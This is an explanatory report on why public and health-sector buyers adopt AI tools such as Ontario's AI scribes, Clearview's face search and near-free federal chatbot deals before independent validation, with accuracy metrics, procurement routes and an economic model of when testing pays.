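# How Buyers Adopt AI Tools Before They Are Validated

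## What validation is, and when in a purchase it could happen

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) buy it from someone else. Police forces buy face-matching software, hospitals buy scores that predict which patients will deteriorate, and ministries buy chatbots. The buyer, often called the deployer in law, is the agency or firm that acquires the tool and uses it on its own cases. The vendor is the company that sells the tool, whether or not it developed the underlying model. Validation means measuring whether a tool does its intended job well enough on cases like those it will be used on. Buyers have repeatedly started using AI tools before anyone independent of the vendor had validated them.

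### One purchase, stage by stage

In April 2025 the Canadian province of Ontario opened a list of approved AI scribes, programs that listen to a doctor and patient talking and then draft the medical note. The province's auditor later examined the purchase in enough detail to show what the buyer knew and could have tested at each stage.

The purchase began with a real need. Family doctors and nurse practitioners in Ontario spend about 19 hours a week on administrative work, and more than 70% report feelings of burnout, according to the Centre for Digital Health Evaluation's *Clinical Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Technology to Reduce Administrative Burden* (2024). Before considering any product, a buyer can already set a pass mark, such as how many wrong drug names it would tolerate per hundred notes, and measure how many the doctors' own notes contain now.

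Market research came next, and Ontario did more of it than most buyers do. The Ministry of Health funded a trial led by OntarioMD, an organisation that helps the province's doctors adopt digital tools. Between March and July 2024, 152 clinicians used one of three AI scribes in 17,415 patient encounters. Researchers from a hospital institute also played recordings of four standard consultations to six scribes. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes for Primary Care* (Ha et al., 2025) reports that they rated the notes good to excellent but found no product consistently free of errors. The researchers knew of no earlier systematic comparison of scribes in primary care, yet two of the six products already had about 13,000 and 21,000 paying users.

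Supply Ontario, the provincial procurement agency, then ran the competition. Vendors first declared that their products met the mandatory requirements, and the agency scored those that declared this out of 530 points. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) shows that the accuracy of the notes counted for 20 points, or 4%, while a business presence in Ontario counted for 159, or 30%. No criterion had a minimum score at this stage, so a bidder could score zero for accuracy and still reach the 371 points required for approval.

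Those 20 points were based on a test. Every bidder received the same two simulated consultations, generated notes without the evaluators watching, signed a statement that nobody had edited the notes, and sent them to medical evaluators. The evaluators found faults in the notes of all 20 vendors that were later approved. Twelve products named a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine made things up, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two recordings. The buyer therefore had evidence of these errors before the award, but its scoring rules still allowed the products to be approved. Supply Ontario rejects the auditor's advice to give accuracy, bias and security more weight, arguing that its mandatory and scored criteria together weigh them properly. It has agreed to set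 minimum thresholds in future.

Authorisation is the decision to let a particular tool run on live cases. US federal agencies must obtain it from a designated official before deployment, while Ontario left the choice to each practice. What the practices had to go on was the launch notice, Supply Ontario's *Enhancing Patient Care* (2025), which described the listed products as ones that "meet provincial requirements for clinical functions, data security and privacy". OntarioMD's chief medical officer told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2025) that primary care physicians had helped to develop every criterion, "from documentation accuracy to workflow fit". A silent trial fits here: the tool runs on live cases while staff cannot see its output, and someone scores that output before it can affect anyone. Evidence at this point can still stop a purchase. The US Department of Veterans Affairs dropped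 a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thinking before it entered production, because, as GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recounts, officials judged that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, is the audit arm of Congress.)

More than 5,000 Ontario physicians were taking part in the scribe programme by the time of the audit, according to Tech Newsday. OntarioMD told doctors in its guidelines to review each note, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. In the first weeks of use, a buyer can check a sample of notes against recordings of real visits, with their accents, background noise and patients who raise several problems at once.

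Monitoring repeats that check over time, especially when the vendor changes the model. Ontario's contracts now require a yearly security report, but it does not measure accuracy. Supply Ontario (2026) invited new vendors to apply for the list in January, four months before the auditor's report was published. A buyer's ability to monitor may depend on terms it agreed to much earlier. Officials at FEMA, the US disaster agency, were short of time and used an existing contract to buy a tool for drafting local disaster plans. GAO reports that they then found the contract gave them no way to require testing after the award.

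Merve Hickok and Evanna Hu (2024), in *Don't Let Governments Buy AI Systems That Ignore Human Rights*, argued for assessment before the award because the buyer has more leverage while it can still specify the work. The Ontario case supports them only in part. A test took place there before the award, but it changed little because nobody had decided beforehand what result would disqualify a product.

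### What buyers take for validation

A file of documents usually accompanies a tool, and most of them answer some other question than whether it works.

A vendor's benchmark comes closest to validation because it measures performance, but on cases the vendor chose. Ontario bought a service that checks people's identity online by matching their faces. The vendor had tested it on 214 people, a group described as "too small" in the vendor's own test report, and the auditor found that the ministry had not challenged the sample size. A test that small can miss a problem in one group. Suppose 20 of those people came from one ethnic group. Even if the system's true rejection rate for that group were nearly 14%, it would still accept all 20 one time in twenty.

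Security certificates, such as a SOC 2 Type 2 report or ISO 27001 certification, cover how a company protects its data and systems. A privacy assessment examines how a product collects, uses and discloses personal information. An AI scribe can satisfy both and still record the wrong drug. In Ontario, 11 of the 20 approved vendors had supplied no outside security audit or certificate, and five had supplied no threat or privacy assessment. Canada Health Infoway, which runs a national scribe programme, lists its evaluation criteria as vendor capabilities, privacy, cybersecurity, integration with record systems and clinical usability. Note accuracy is not listed separately, though it may be part of clinical usability.

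A regulator's clearance determines whether a company may sell a product for a stated purpose. The amount of testing behind that clearance varies with the class of product. In April 2025, England's National Health Service told its organisations to use only AI scribes registered as Class I medical devices. Class I is the lowest risk class, and its manufacturers generally declare for themselves that their products meet the requirements.

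A satisfied pilot group is the most persuasive substitute for validation because its enthusiasm is sincere. In the Ontario trial, 82.3% of the clinicians wanted to keep using a scribe, and 65.8% found the notes accurate. At least 16% must therefore have wanted to keep a tool whose notes they did not rate as accurate, which is reasonable if it saves them time. Their reported administrative time fell from 14.3 to 11.0 hours a week, about 23%. In a simulation with nine clinicians, the time spent documenting each visit fell by 69.5%. OntarioMD told the public that participating doctors had reported "70% to 90% less time on paperwork", which is much closer to the simulation result than to the reduction reported in the trial. The Centre for Digital Health Evaluation was more careful, warning that the participants had volunteered because they wanted relief from paperwork and that they had estimated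 their own hours.

### How to express accuracy

Suppose a hospital tests a tool that flags patients likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. These counts are invented.

| | Develops sepsis | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the patient | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Tool does not flag | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with sepsis whom the tool flags (40 of 50, or 80%). *Specificity* is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag (855 of 950, or 90%). *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis (40 of 135, or about 30%). *Accuracy* is the share of all patients whom the tool classifies correctly. It is 89.5% here, but a tool that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate.

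Positive predictive value depends on how common the condition is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

In a ward where 10 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, the same tool, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would flag 8 true cases and 99 false ones. Its positive predictive value would drop to about 7%.

Many tools produce a risk score, a number that estimates how likely an outcome is, and flag cases that score above a threshold the buyer picks. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. The *area under the curve* (AUC) summarises performance over all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Vendors often quote the AUC, but it doesn't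 show how many false alarms the tool will raise at the threshold the staff will use.

*Calibration* is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. Of the patients to whom a well-calibrated tool assigns a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 develop the condition. A tool can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. If every score from a well-calibrated tool were halved, the AUC would stay the same, but every probability would be too low and a fixed threshold would miss patients it used to catch.

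Similar measures apply to scribes, even though they produce text. Omissions lower the share of spoken facts that reach the note, which corresponds to sensitivity. Inventions lower the share of facts in the note that somebody said, which corresponds to positive predictive value. Specificity has no counterpart because nobody can count the things that were never said.

### Who ran the test, on whose data, for which use

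Any of these figures is only as informative as the test behind it, and it matters who ran the test because a vendor can choose the cases, repeat the run and report the better result. Independent validation is done by someone who neither sells the tool nor takes the seller's money. Ontario's award test was marked independently, but the vendors ran their own software unobserved. Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff (2026), two doctors who use scribes, argued in *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons to learn* that the agency's reliance on vendors' unverified statements was a more significant finding than the invented content that made the headlines.

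The choice of test data matters because a tool's performance varies with patients, equipment and habits, as the sepsis example shows. Local validation uses the buyer's own data, staff and workflow. It may not be independent, since a vendor's engineers can run the test inside the buyer's hospital. Independent validation can also use data from elsewhere, as Ha and colleagues did with recordings from a medical examination. Under US federal guidance, test data should be inaccessible to the vendor and resemble the data in use as closely as possible. The test also needs enough data, because a scribe that gets one note in five wrong would still pass a test of two recordings 64% of the time.

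A validation result applies only to the task the testers set. Good performance at matching a face to an identity document does not carry over to searching a police database for a stranger. An AI scribe that handles a 15-minute consultation in English may fail when a relative interprets for the patient.

### The validation gap

The validation gap is the time between a tool's first operational use and its first independent validation for that use. Both dates are harder to find than one would expect.

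The starting date is the day the tool's output was first used in a real case, which is rarely the day the contract began. Ontario's arrangement took effect on 27 April 2025, according to Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*, but clinicians in the trial had been using AI scribes with patients since March 2024, and others had bought their own subscriptions. Official records can also give inconsistent dates. The auditor's report gives May 2024 as the go-live date for the Ontario government's Microsoft chatbot in one place, but states elsewhere that all staff received it in October.

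The sensible end date is the day results became available to buyers, since nobody can act on a test still in progress. The results also need to identify the product, its version and the use tested. Ha and colleagues withheld the product names, so a clinic cannot tell from their paper whether its own scribe did well. The auditor described no independent accuracy test of the approved products on real consultations. On that evidence, the gap was still open in May 2026, more than a year after the arrangement began and about 26 months after the trial began. An average that covers only tools that were eventually tested will understate how long buyers go without evidence, because it leaves out the gaps that never close.

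### The case for using a tool first

There is a serious argument for tolerating some gap between adoption and validation, because delay also harms people. When the Ontario trial's results came out, the head of the Ontario Medical Association, quoted by OntarioMD, pointed to the 2.5 million people in the province without a family doctor and wanted AI scribes for every physician. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, sees strong demand from clinicians and measurable benefits, and worries that fragmented procurement and regulation will hold them back. Leaders at the US Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that a standard contract can take two years to award, and that at that pace agencies are "no longer purchasing innovation".

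Using a tool in practice also produces evidence that laboratory tests on recordings cannot, such as how often clinicians use it and how much time it saves them. A study led by Lisa Rotenstein of the University of California, San Francisco, which TUN reported, found that AI scribes modestly reduced the average time clinicians spend on records. Clinicians who used a scribe for more than half their visits saved about twice the average, but only about a third of users did so.

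Using a tool produces evidence mainly about what the software logs automatically, such as minutes and clicks. A wrong drug name goes undetected unless someone compares the note with the conversation, so the absence of reported patient harm in Ontario is weak reassurance. Testing does not always delay use. Nearly ten months passed between the end of the Ontario trial and the start of the arrangement, long enough to check the three trial products on a proper sample of consultations without making any doctor wait. Some buyers test products as part of the purchase. Officials on Maven, a US military programme that uses AI to pick out potential targets in imagery, told GAO that they gave several vendors small contracts and tested their products before committing to larger ones.

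## Purchase routes that bring AI in without a test

Ontario's AI scribes went through a competition that included a test, though the test counted for little. Many tools reach staff without a competition or a test. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities about how their cities buy AI. In a full tender, the city publishes a request for proposals, a panel scores the bids, the leading vendors demonstrate their products, and the two sides sign a contract. Some cities also require a council vote. But the interviewees said AI often came in by other routes, which skipped the competition, the negotiation or both.

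A full tender doesn't guarantee a test either. The cities' IT reviewers typically looked at security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems. They seldom asked whether the product did its job, because buyers of ordinary software tend to assume that it works as programmed. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor that it might give wrong answers. A tender does give somebody outside the team that wants the tool a chance to ask for evidence, and its contract can oblige the vendor to supply it, but the faster routes remove one or both of these safeguards.

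### Small purchases and gifts

Governments let employees make small purchases without a tender. The limit varied among the seven cities, and below it an employee could pay with a government card and accept the vendor's standard terms. One of the cities ran a generative AI pilot for $5. A procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that such limits "triage risk" by treating the most expensive projects as the riskiest. This approach makes sense for office chairs but works badly for software, because even a free account can influence decisions about thousands of people.

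*AI Procurement Checklists* (2024) describes the price threshold as a loophole because contracts below it rarely go through vendor scoring, legal vetting or the extra evaluations that some jurisdictions require for AI. Even a small purchase can affect many people. For one parking study, the vendor recorded parking activity with cameras and analysed it with AI. The paper also describes a second gap, unrelated to price. Special rules for AI apply only when an agency sets out to buy AI, and not when it orders another product that turns out to rely mainly on AI. Officials also said that some agencies did not know the rules existed.

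Donated AI tools can bypass purchasing review because they have no price. Palantir, a data-analysis company, gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a "philanthropic gift". One of the seven cities closes this gap by sending anything that involves an outside company through central review, and it requires a contract and a written description of the work even for donations. In another, the IT office struggled to find out about small purchases before departments made them.

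### Free trials and personal accounts

Clearview AI, a New York company, sells police a search engine for faces, built on more than 3 billion photographs that it copied from social media and other websites without permission. For a time it bypassed police departments and offered free trials to individual officers, most with unlimited searches for 30 days. Police in Lakeland, Florida, received an email in November 2019 that read, "It only takes one minute to install". Software companies such as Slack and Dropbox sell in a similar way, hoping that employees who like the product will press their employer to pay for it.

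In 2021 BuzzFeed News published a list of 1,803 public agencies whose staff had used or tested Clearview before February 2020 and had run almost 340,000 searches in total. The data came from an unnamed source, and Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed it. Some of the searches were demonstrations at trade shows or officers looking up a colleague, so the total overstates use in real investigations. When reporters contacted the agencies, 337 confirmed that employees had tested or used the software, 210 denied it, and 1,159 did not respond.

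Nobody knows how many managers were unaware, but two of the counts give a minimum. Officials at 34 public bodies said they had found employees using Clearview without approval. Representatives of 69 bodies first denied any use, then checked and found some. If all 69 are among the 337 that confirmed use, about one in five of those had first denied it. A police captain in Chula Vista, California, said, "Our officers can't sign up for something like that on their own." He later found that a few had, and that they had used Clearview to investigate threats against schools. In Tacoma, Washington, one officer ran nearly 800 searches during a year-long trial.

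These trials avoided every review a purchase would have triggered, because they were free and the people who would have run the review did not know about them. The company's marketing claimed that the software was "100% accurate across all demographic groups", but a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union said the company had never substantiated this.

A free trial can work as a rough test. The police chief of Wilson's Mills, North Carolina, searched for two people he knew, got no matches and was unimpressed. In Leawood, Kansas, two employees ran 50 searches before their department decided not to buy. But when officers search for an unknown suspect and get a plausible match, they learn whether it is correct only if the investigation later settles the matter. After March 2020, Clearview required a superior's approval and an administrator to monitor use. Managers could then see who was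 searching, but not how often the matches were wrong.

An employee needs only a personal account to use a general-purpose chatbot, not even a trial. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) cites a July 2026 Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools their organisation had not sanctioned. The true share may be higher, since some people may not admit to it. The figure also covers only government staff, though employees of private companies use unsanctioned tools too, and it doesn't distinguish rewriting an email from weighing evidence in a case. Johnson and colleagues point to earlier research in which government staff used such tools in child welfare cases. An IT leader also told them of an employee whose free transcription tool could have passed residents' information to its vendor.

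Personal accounts also make later validation difficult. The employer has no record of what staff asked, what the chatbot answered or which answers staff used in decisions, so it can't go back and count the errors.

### AI that arrives inside other software

Buyers sometimes review a product properly, but as something other than AI. GAO's April 2026 study examined 13 AI acquisitions at four US federal agencies, along with 44 contracts and agreements the agencies signed between September 2018 and February 2025. The auditors chose the cases for variety, so the study shows how each route works but not how common it is.

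The audit report contrasts agency-directed purchases with vendor-driven ones. In an agency-directed purchase, officials start from a need, plan the acquisition and write terms about AI into the contract. In a vendor-driven purchase, the company introduces an AI capability that the agency's requirements did not include. For example, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, acquired software to track building and equipment maintenance, and it came with a customer-support chatbot. GSA officials told the auditors that the vendor had offered the chatbot as an extra and that none of GSA's requirements called for it.

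Without a requirement, nobody had to decide in advance what share of questions the chatbot should answer correctly, or who would check. GAO warns that buyers who leave AI terms out of a contract run a greater risk of unexpected costs and of "model drift", in which a model becomes less reliable over time. Hospitals get many AI features in a similar way, from the companies that supply their electronic records.

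A buyer may be unable to change an AI tool that it dislikes. Colleges, for example, use vendors' software to predict which students will drop out. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fairness Theatre* that vendor contracts generally bar the college from inspecting or modifying the model. The college can adjust the scores, but it can't find out why the model produced them.

### Borrowed contracts and special agreements

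A city can also adopt a contract that another government has signed with the vendor, a practice known as piggybacking. The second buyer skips competitive bidding and, often, negotiation. If the first government tested the tool, it did so on its own residents and for its own purpose. Skipping negotiation is also a problem because cities are trying to govern AI largely through the contract terms they negotiate. Many have taken language from the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments whose model terms require vendors to let buyers monitor and audit performance. Johnson and colleagues found that such terms often never reached borrowed contracts, because nobody reopened those contracts to add them. FEMA's existing contract for its disaster-planning tool left similarly little room for new terms, and the agency had retired the tool by February 2026.

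Some federal agencies can go further and leave the usual rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation, altogether. Congress lets them sign "other transaction agreements", which it intended partly to attract companies put off by government accounting rules, slow awards and demands for intellectual property. In July 2025 the Department of Defense signed such agreements with four leading AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million. (A ceiling is the most the department may spend, not what it has spent.)

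Ordinary federal contracts contain many clauses by default, but under these agreements officials must decide which protections to include. GAO's example of a clause the agreements may lack concerns cost oversight, so they don't necessarily involve less testing. But GAO has previously found that they carry a risk of less accountability and transparency. According to guidance from the White House budget office, agencies may need more transparency for high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

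### Near-free offers to the US government

In April 2025 GSA launched OneGov, a programme that negotiates prices once for the whole federal government. By August it had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GSA (2025) announced that any agency in the executive, legislative or judicial branch could use Anthropic's Claude for up to a year for $1. Other companies followed with similar offers, which GSA listed in May 2026 in *OneGov IT*, the programme's price list. Some companies have since replaced these offers with billing by the token, the fragment of text they use to measure usage.

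| Product | Introductory price | Terms as of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | $1 per agency | 50% off usage charges until the end of 2028 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | $1 per agency | 40% off usage charges until January 2029 |
| Gemini (Google) | $0.47 per agency | Same price until 28 February 2027 |
| Grok (xAI) | $0.42 per organisation | Offer listed until 14 March 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | Offer listed until 30 April 2027 |
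| Copilot (Microsoft) | Free for the first year | Dates vary |

The price list gives ChatGPT's price as $1 per user, but Will (2026), in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, reports $1 per agency. An agency with 50,000 staff would therefore pay either $50,000 or $1, both far less than the $9 million a year it would owe at $15 per user per month, the licence fee that OpenAI waived in its later deal. A GSA official said agencies had placed more than 120 orders by May 2026, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people.

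A OneGov purchase skips few formal requirements. GSA tells agencies that they must still obtain quotes, document the order and follow their own approval policies. Its description of the standard terms mentions support, software patches and access controls. But the $1 price removes most of the incentive to look closely. A proper test of a chatbot on an agency's own work costs far more than that, and a manager who is used to matching scrutiny to price will find the test hard to justify.

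GSA can't do that test for every agency, because one agency may use a chatbot to summarise inspection reports while another uses the same chatbot to draft letters about benefits. However, GSA officials told GAO that they run leading models through a set of performance tests for USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several chatbots, partly to find out whether new versions justify their higher prices. The results help an agency choose between models, but they don't show how often the chosen model will be wrong about that agency's cases.

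A central agreement can also weaken the leverage an agency needs to make the vendor correct errors. A former acting chief AI officer at the Department of Transportation told FedScoop that accountability could become muddled if GSA's contracting officers stood between the agency and the company.

### After the free period

Jessica Tillipman, who heads government procurement law studies at George Washington University, argues that promotional prices make a deal look low-risk while the real costs come later. Quoted by FedScoop, she says there are few technical barriers to switching, but staff build projects, habits and routines around one product, and an agency that wants to leave has to undo months of them. She notes that federal purchasing rules include a warning about vendors that price below cost to win a contract.

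After a series of cyberattacks in the early 2020s, the federal government accepted a "free" security upgrade from Microsoft, which also pledged $150 million in technical services. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compares that offer with the AI deals under the heading "There's no such thing as a free lunch". A security product is especially hard to give up because an agency that declines to pay when the free period ends must replace it or lose part of its defences.

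Events in 2026 gave some idea of how much work can be lost when an agency drops a chatbot. The Department of Health and Human Services had made Claude available to all its staff in December 2025, as FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide* reported. Within months it cut off access, after President Trump declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". One employee of the Food and Drug Administration, part of the department, told NOTUS that the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". This is one person's estimate, and those 18 months must have begun before OneGov existed, so it concerns the work lost by abandoning an established tool, whatever its price. GSA also removed Anthropic from USAi and from its main purchasing catalogue, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026), but signed a new agreement with the company that October.

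The renewals only partly support Tillipman's prediction that agencies would lose their bargaining power at renewal. ChatGPT went from a nominal price to half the normal usage charge, and Claude went from a nominal price to 60% of it. But neither new deal requires a minimum purchase, so an agency can cut its use or stop. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) cites the analyst firm Gartner as saying that vendors do not make clear how they count and charge for tokens, so the bills may be hard to forecast. *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports that Google kept its 47-cent price, which delays any test of the prediction for Gemini until March 2027.

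Lock-in weakens the effect of a bad test result. A high error rate is a reason not to buy a tool, but a buyer who finds it after a year of use has to weigh it against the disruption of taking the tool away from people who rely on it. The free year gave agencies enough time to test the products on their own work, but its most visible result was usage data. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, said in December 2025 that he expected vendors to use those data to set renewal prices. GSA credits OneGov with nearly $1.7 billion in savings, $1.4 billion of it from AI tools, a figure that doesn't depend on whether the tools' answers were right.

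### What the fast routes are good for

Buying quickly has value in a market that changes every few months. A senior GSA official compared today's AI companies to the search engines of the early 2000s and warned agencies against committing to the next AltaVista. A short, cheap agreement limits that risk better than a long contract. Vendor-driven buying also gives agencies upgrades sooner, and a shared agreement spares dozens of offices from negotiating the same terms separately. Some users also had serious reasons for wanting a tool quickly. Police in Raleigh, North Carolina, and Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, told BuzzFeed News that they had used Clearview in investigations of child predators.

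Approved tools may also draw staff away from personal accounts. An agency that offers a chatbot under its own contract can set rules for data and keep records that it can later use to test the tool. FedScoop raises the concern that employees who lose an approved tool will turn to unapproved ones. A strict ban could therefore leave an agency with the same errors and less chance of finding them.

Three of the seven cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had tried to keep the fast purchase routes while adding a separate AI review. An employee who wants a tool, even a free one, fills in a form or contacts IT specialists, who assess the risks before anyone acquires it. Some of these cities add requirements for high-risk systems, such as regular monitoring after deployment. The review works best where all purchases already pass through one system. One city built it into its online purchasing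 software and is fairly confident of catching any AI bought that way. Few of the other cities had such a centralised system. Their IT staff usually became involved only when a formal tender began, so they could miss tools acquired without one.

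## Why buyers do not wait for evidence

The fast purchase routes explain how an untested tool can reach staff, but not why buyers often skip testing even when they have time for it, as Ontario and the US agencies with near-free chatbots had. Carelessness may explain some of this, but economists and sociologists have found reasons why careful buyers might also act before they have evidence.

### Quality that buyers cannot see

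The best-known economic explanation comes from the market for used cars. Someone who has driven a car for a year has a good idea whether it is a "lemon", American slang for a bad one, but a potential buyer does not. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) showed how this difference in knowledge can ruin a market. Buyers who can't tell the cars apart will pay the same price for all of them. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, who keep them, so the average quality of the cars on sale falls. Buyers then offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars drop out too.

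Akerlof's worked example shows that trade can stop entirely. Suppose the quality of cars, x, is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every sale could leave both better off. At a price P of up to 2, only owners who value their cars at P or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then P/2, which is worth 1.5 × P/2, or 0.75P, to a buyer. At any price, buyers would pay more than the average car on offer is worth to them, so nobody buys.

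The market for AI tools has not collapsed like this. One reason is that many buyers don't lower their offers to allow for bad products. Johnson and colleagues found in interviews that city staff tend to assume software works as programmed. Another reason, also from Akerlof's paper, is that trade goes ahead normally when buyer and seller are equally ignorant and make the same guess about quality. A vendor often doesn't know how its tool will perform on a particular hospital's patients, and neither does the hospital, so if they are equally hopeful they can easily agree on a price.

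Akerlof's point about incentives still applies. When buyers judge each product by the reputation of the whole group, most of the reward for making a better one goes to the group, so the individual seller has little reason to improve. In Ontario's competition, a scribe vendor could have gained far more points by opening an office in the province than by halving its drug-name errors.

Akerlof listed several arrangements that help. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller, and a brand name lets disappointed customers punish the company by buying less later. Both depend on the customer noticing the failure. Drivers notice when a car breaks down, but a police force may never learn that its software failed to find the right face. Licences and certificates avoid this weakness if the certifier tests the right thing.

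### Copying other buyers

A buyer who can't judge a tool can still see who else uses it. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000; first published in 1983) describes three processes that make organisations in the same field more alike: coercion by the bodies they depend on, shared professional norms, and imitation. The article links imitation to uncertainty about goals and technology.

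Coercion can be mild, as when the Obama administration's 2011 "Cloud First" policy told US agencies to use cloud services whenever a secure, reliable and cost-effective option existed. Dudley finds nearly identical language in the current administration's statements about AI. Financial pressure can have a similar effect. Over the past decade, the public share of funding for Ontario's colleges fell from 54% to 32%, which made them more dependent on student fees. McConvey and colleagues link this pressure to the colleges' growing use of vendors' software to predict which students will leave.

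Imitation is harder to observe because copying looks much like independent choice. DiMaggio and Powell argued that the first organisations to adopt something new usually want better performance, but that once enough others have adopted it, adoption "provides legitimacy rather than improves performance". A hospital manager who refuses to install a risk score that neighbouring hospitals use has to defend that decision alone, while one who installs it can point to those hospitals if it fails.

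O'Neill, Pouder and Buchholtz (1998) quoted that argument in *Patterns in the Diffusion of Strategies Across Organizations* while trying to explain why mergers and mass layoffs remained popular with companies despite disappointing results. Each company that joins a bandwagon adds to the pressure on others to join, and earlier modelling had suggested that bandwagons grow larger when returns are more uncertain. One computer simulation showed that a practice could spread without having succeeded anywhere. A company may adopt a practice it doubts because it fears that competitors will make it work. Companies that join late also tend to overlook how their circumstances differ from the pioneers', so a strategy that worked at first may fail later.

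*Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* found that uncertainty made organisations more likely to copy common practices, but no more likely to copy successful ones. They copied successful practices only when the results were very conspicuous. None of this research concerned AI tools, so it offers a plausible explanation of AI buying but no direct proof. The findings do fit a market where popularity is much easier to observe than accuracy. Some of the scribes tested in Ontario had thousands of paying users before anyone had published a systematic comparison.

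Copying other buyers can save a lot of effort if an early buyer tested the tool well. But a newcomer sees only that other organisations bought the tool, not why, so many buyers can reassure each other when none of them has tested it.

### Who pays for the test, and who gets hurt

If one hospital spends six months measuring how often a sepsis score is wrong, every other hospital with the same score can use the result without repeating the work. O'Neill and colleagues cite a similar problem with new strategies: pioneers' successes become public goods, so people are tempted to let someone else experiment and then copy whatever works. If every hospital waits for another to run the test, none of them runs it. The results don't transfer perfectly, since patients and equipment differ, but a high error rate at one hospital would still be a good reason for the others to check their own.

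The buyer also may not be the one who suffers when a tool fails. McConvey and colleagues illustrate this with a scenario based on their fieldwork at an Ontario college. The software flags a first-year student, largely because of her postal code, her funding and her parents' lack of a college education. She is managing well, but the flag uses up one of the adviser's scarce appointments. An international student is struggling with coursework in his third language, but the model gives him a good chance of success, so he isn't flagged. The adviser first hears of him when he fails to register for the next term.

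The college loses some of its adviser's time and perhaps a student's fees, while the student may lose a degree. Economists call this kind of harm to people outside a deal an externality. The student is also unlikely to complain, because he doesn't know that the software scored him or that a different score would have brought him help.

If a college tries to correct such errors, the fairness figures on its dashboard could improve while its students are no better served. McConvey and colleagues used 168,550 student records to test six ways of making a model's scores fairer without changing the model, which is about all a vendor's customer can usually do. The adjustments moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing them, and two favoured groups that were already better off. The researchers used their own model and data from a single college, so the sizes of these effects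 may differ elsewhere.

### A worked example

A small model shows how these causes combine. The numbers are invented, and all amounts are in thousands of dollars.

A tool works with probability p. If it works, it benefits the buyer by b a month. If it doesn't, it does harm of h a month, of which the buyer bears a share s and other people bear the rest. A test takes T months, costs c and is always right. The tool will be obsolete H months from now, whether or not the buyer tests it. A buyer who skips the test never notices if the tool doesn't work.

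Using the tool at once is worth H × (p·b − (1 − p)·s·h) to the buyer on average. Testing first is worth p·b·(H − T) − c, because the buyer gives up T months of benefit and then uses the tool only if it works. Testing therefore pays when

(1 − p)·s·h·H > T·p·b + c

The left side is the expected harm that the test would spare the buyer. The right side is the expected benefit that the buyer would lose by waiting, plus the cost of the test.

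Let p = 0.7, b = 100, h = 200, T = 6, c = 150 and H = 36. The right side is 420 + 150 = 570 and the left side is 2,160s, so testing pays only if the buyer bears more than about 26% of the harm. Suppose it bears 20%. Using the tool at once is then worth $2,088,000 to the buyer and testing first is worth $1,950,000, so the buyer gains $138,000 by skipping the test. When everyone's harm is counted, using the tool at once is worth only $360,000, almost $1.6 million less than testing first, which is still worth $1,950,000.

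A shorter product life makes testing much less worthwhile. The test takes just as long and costs just as much, but the buyer has less time to benefit from the result. If the tool lasts 12 months, testing is worthwhile only if the buyer bears at least about 79% of the harm. If it lasts nine months, testing is not worthwhile even for a buyer that bears all of it. So a buyer can have a sound reason to skip a six-month test of a model that the vendor will soon replace, even if all the harm would fall on that buyer.

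The table gives the share of the harm that a buyer must bear before testing pays, with one assumption changed at a time.

| | Tool lasts 36 months | 12 months | 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 0.26 | 0.79 | Never pays |
| The test is free but still takes 6 months | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| The test takes 1 month | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| The buyer is 90% sure that the tool works | 0.96 | Never pays | Never pays |
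| Staff use the tool while the test runs | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.83 |

The delay matters more than the price of the test here, since it accounts for 420 of the 570. A subsidy for testing would help less than a set of test cases that the buyer could rerun on each new version. Delay is a loss when a tool works, as with a hospital alert system whose benefits researchers have measured. The size of that loss in the model depends on the fixed end date. If testing postponed the tool's useful life without shortening it, and the buyer didn't mind the wait, the threshold for a 36-month tool would drop to 7%.

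Confidence has an even larger effect. A buyer who believes a vendor's claims, and so puts the chance of success at 90%, has almost no reason to test the tool, because failure seems less likely and waiting seems to give up more benefit. An unsupported claim of accuracy can therefore discourage a buyer from checking whether the claim is true.

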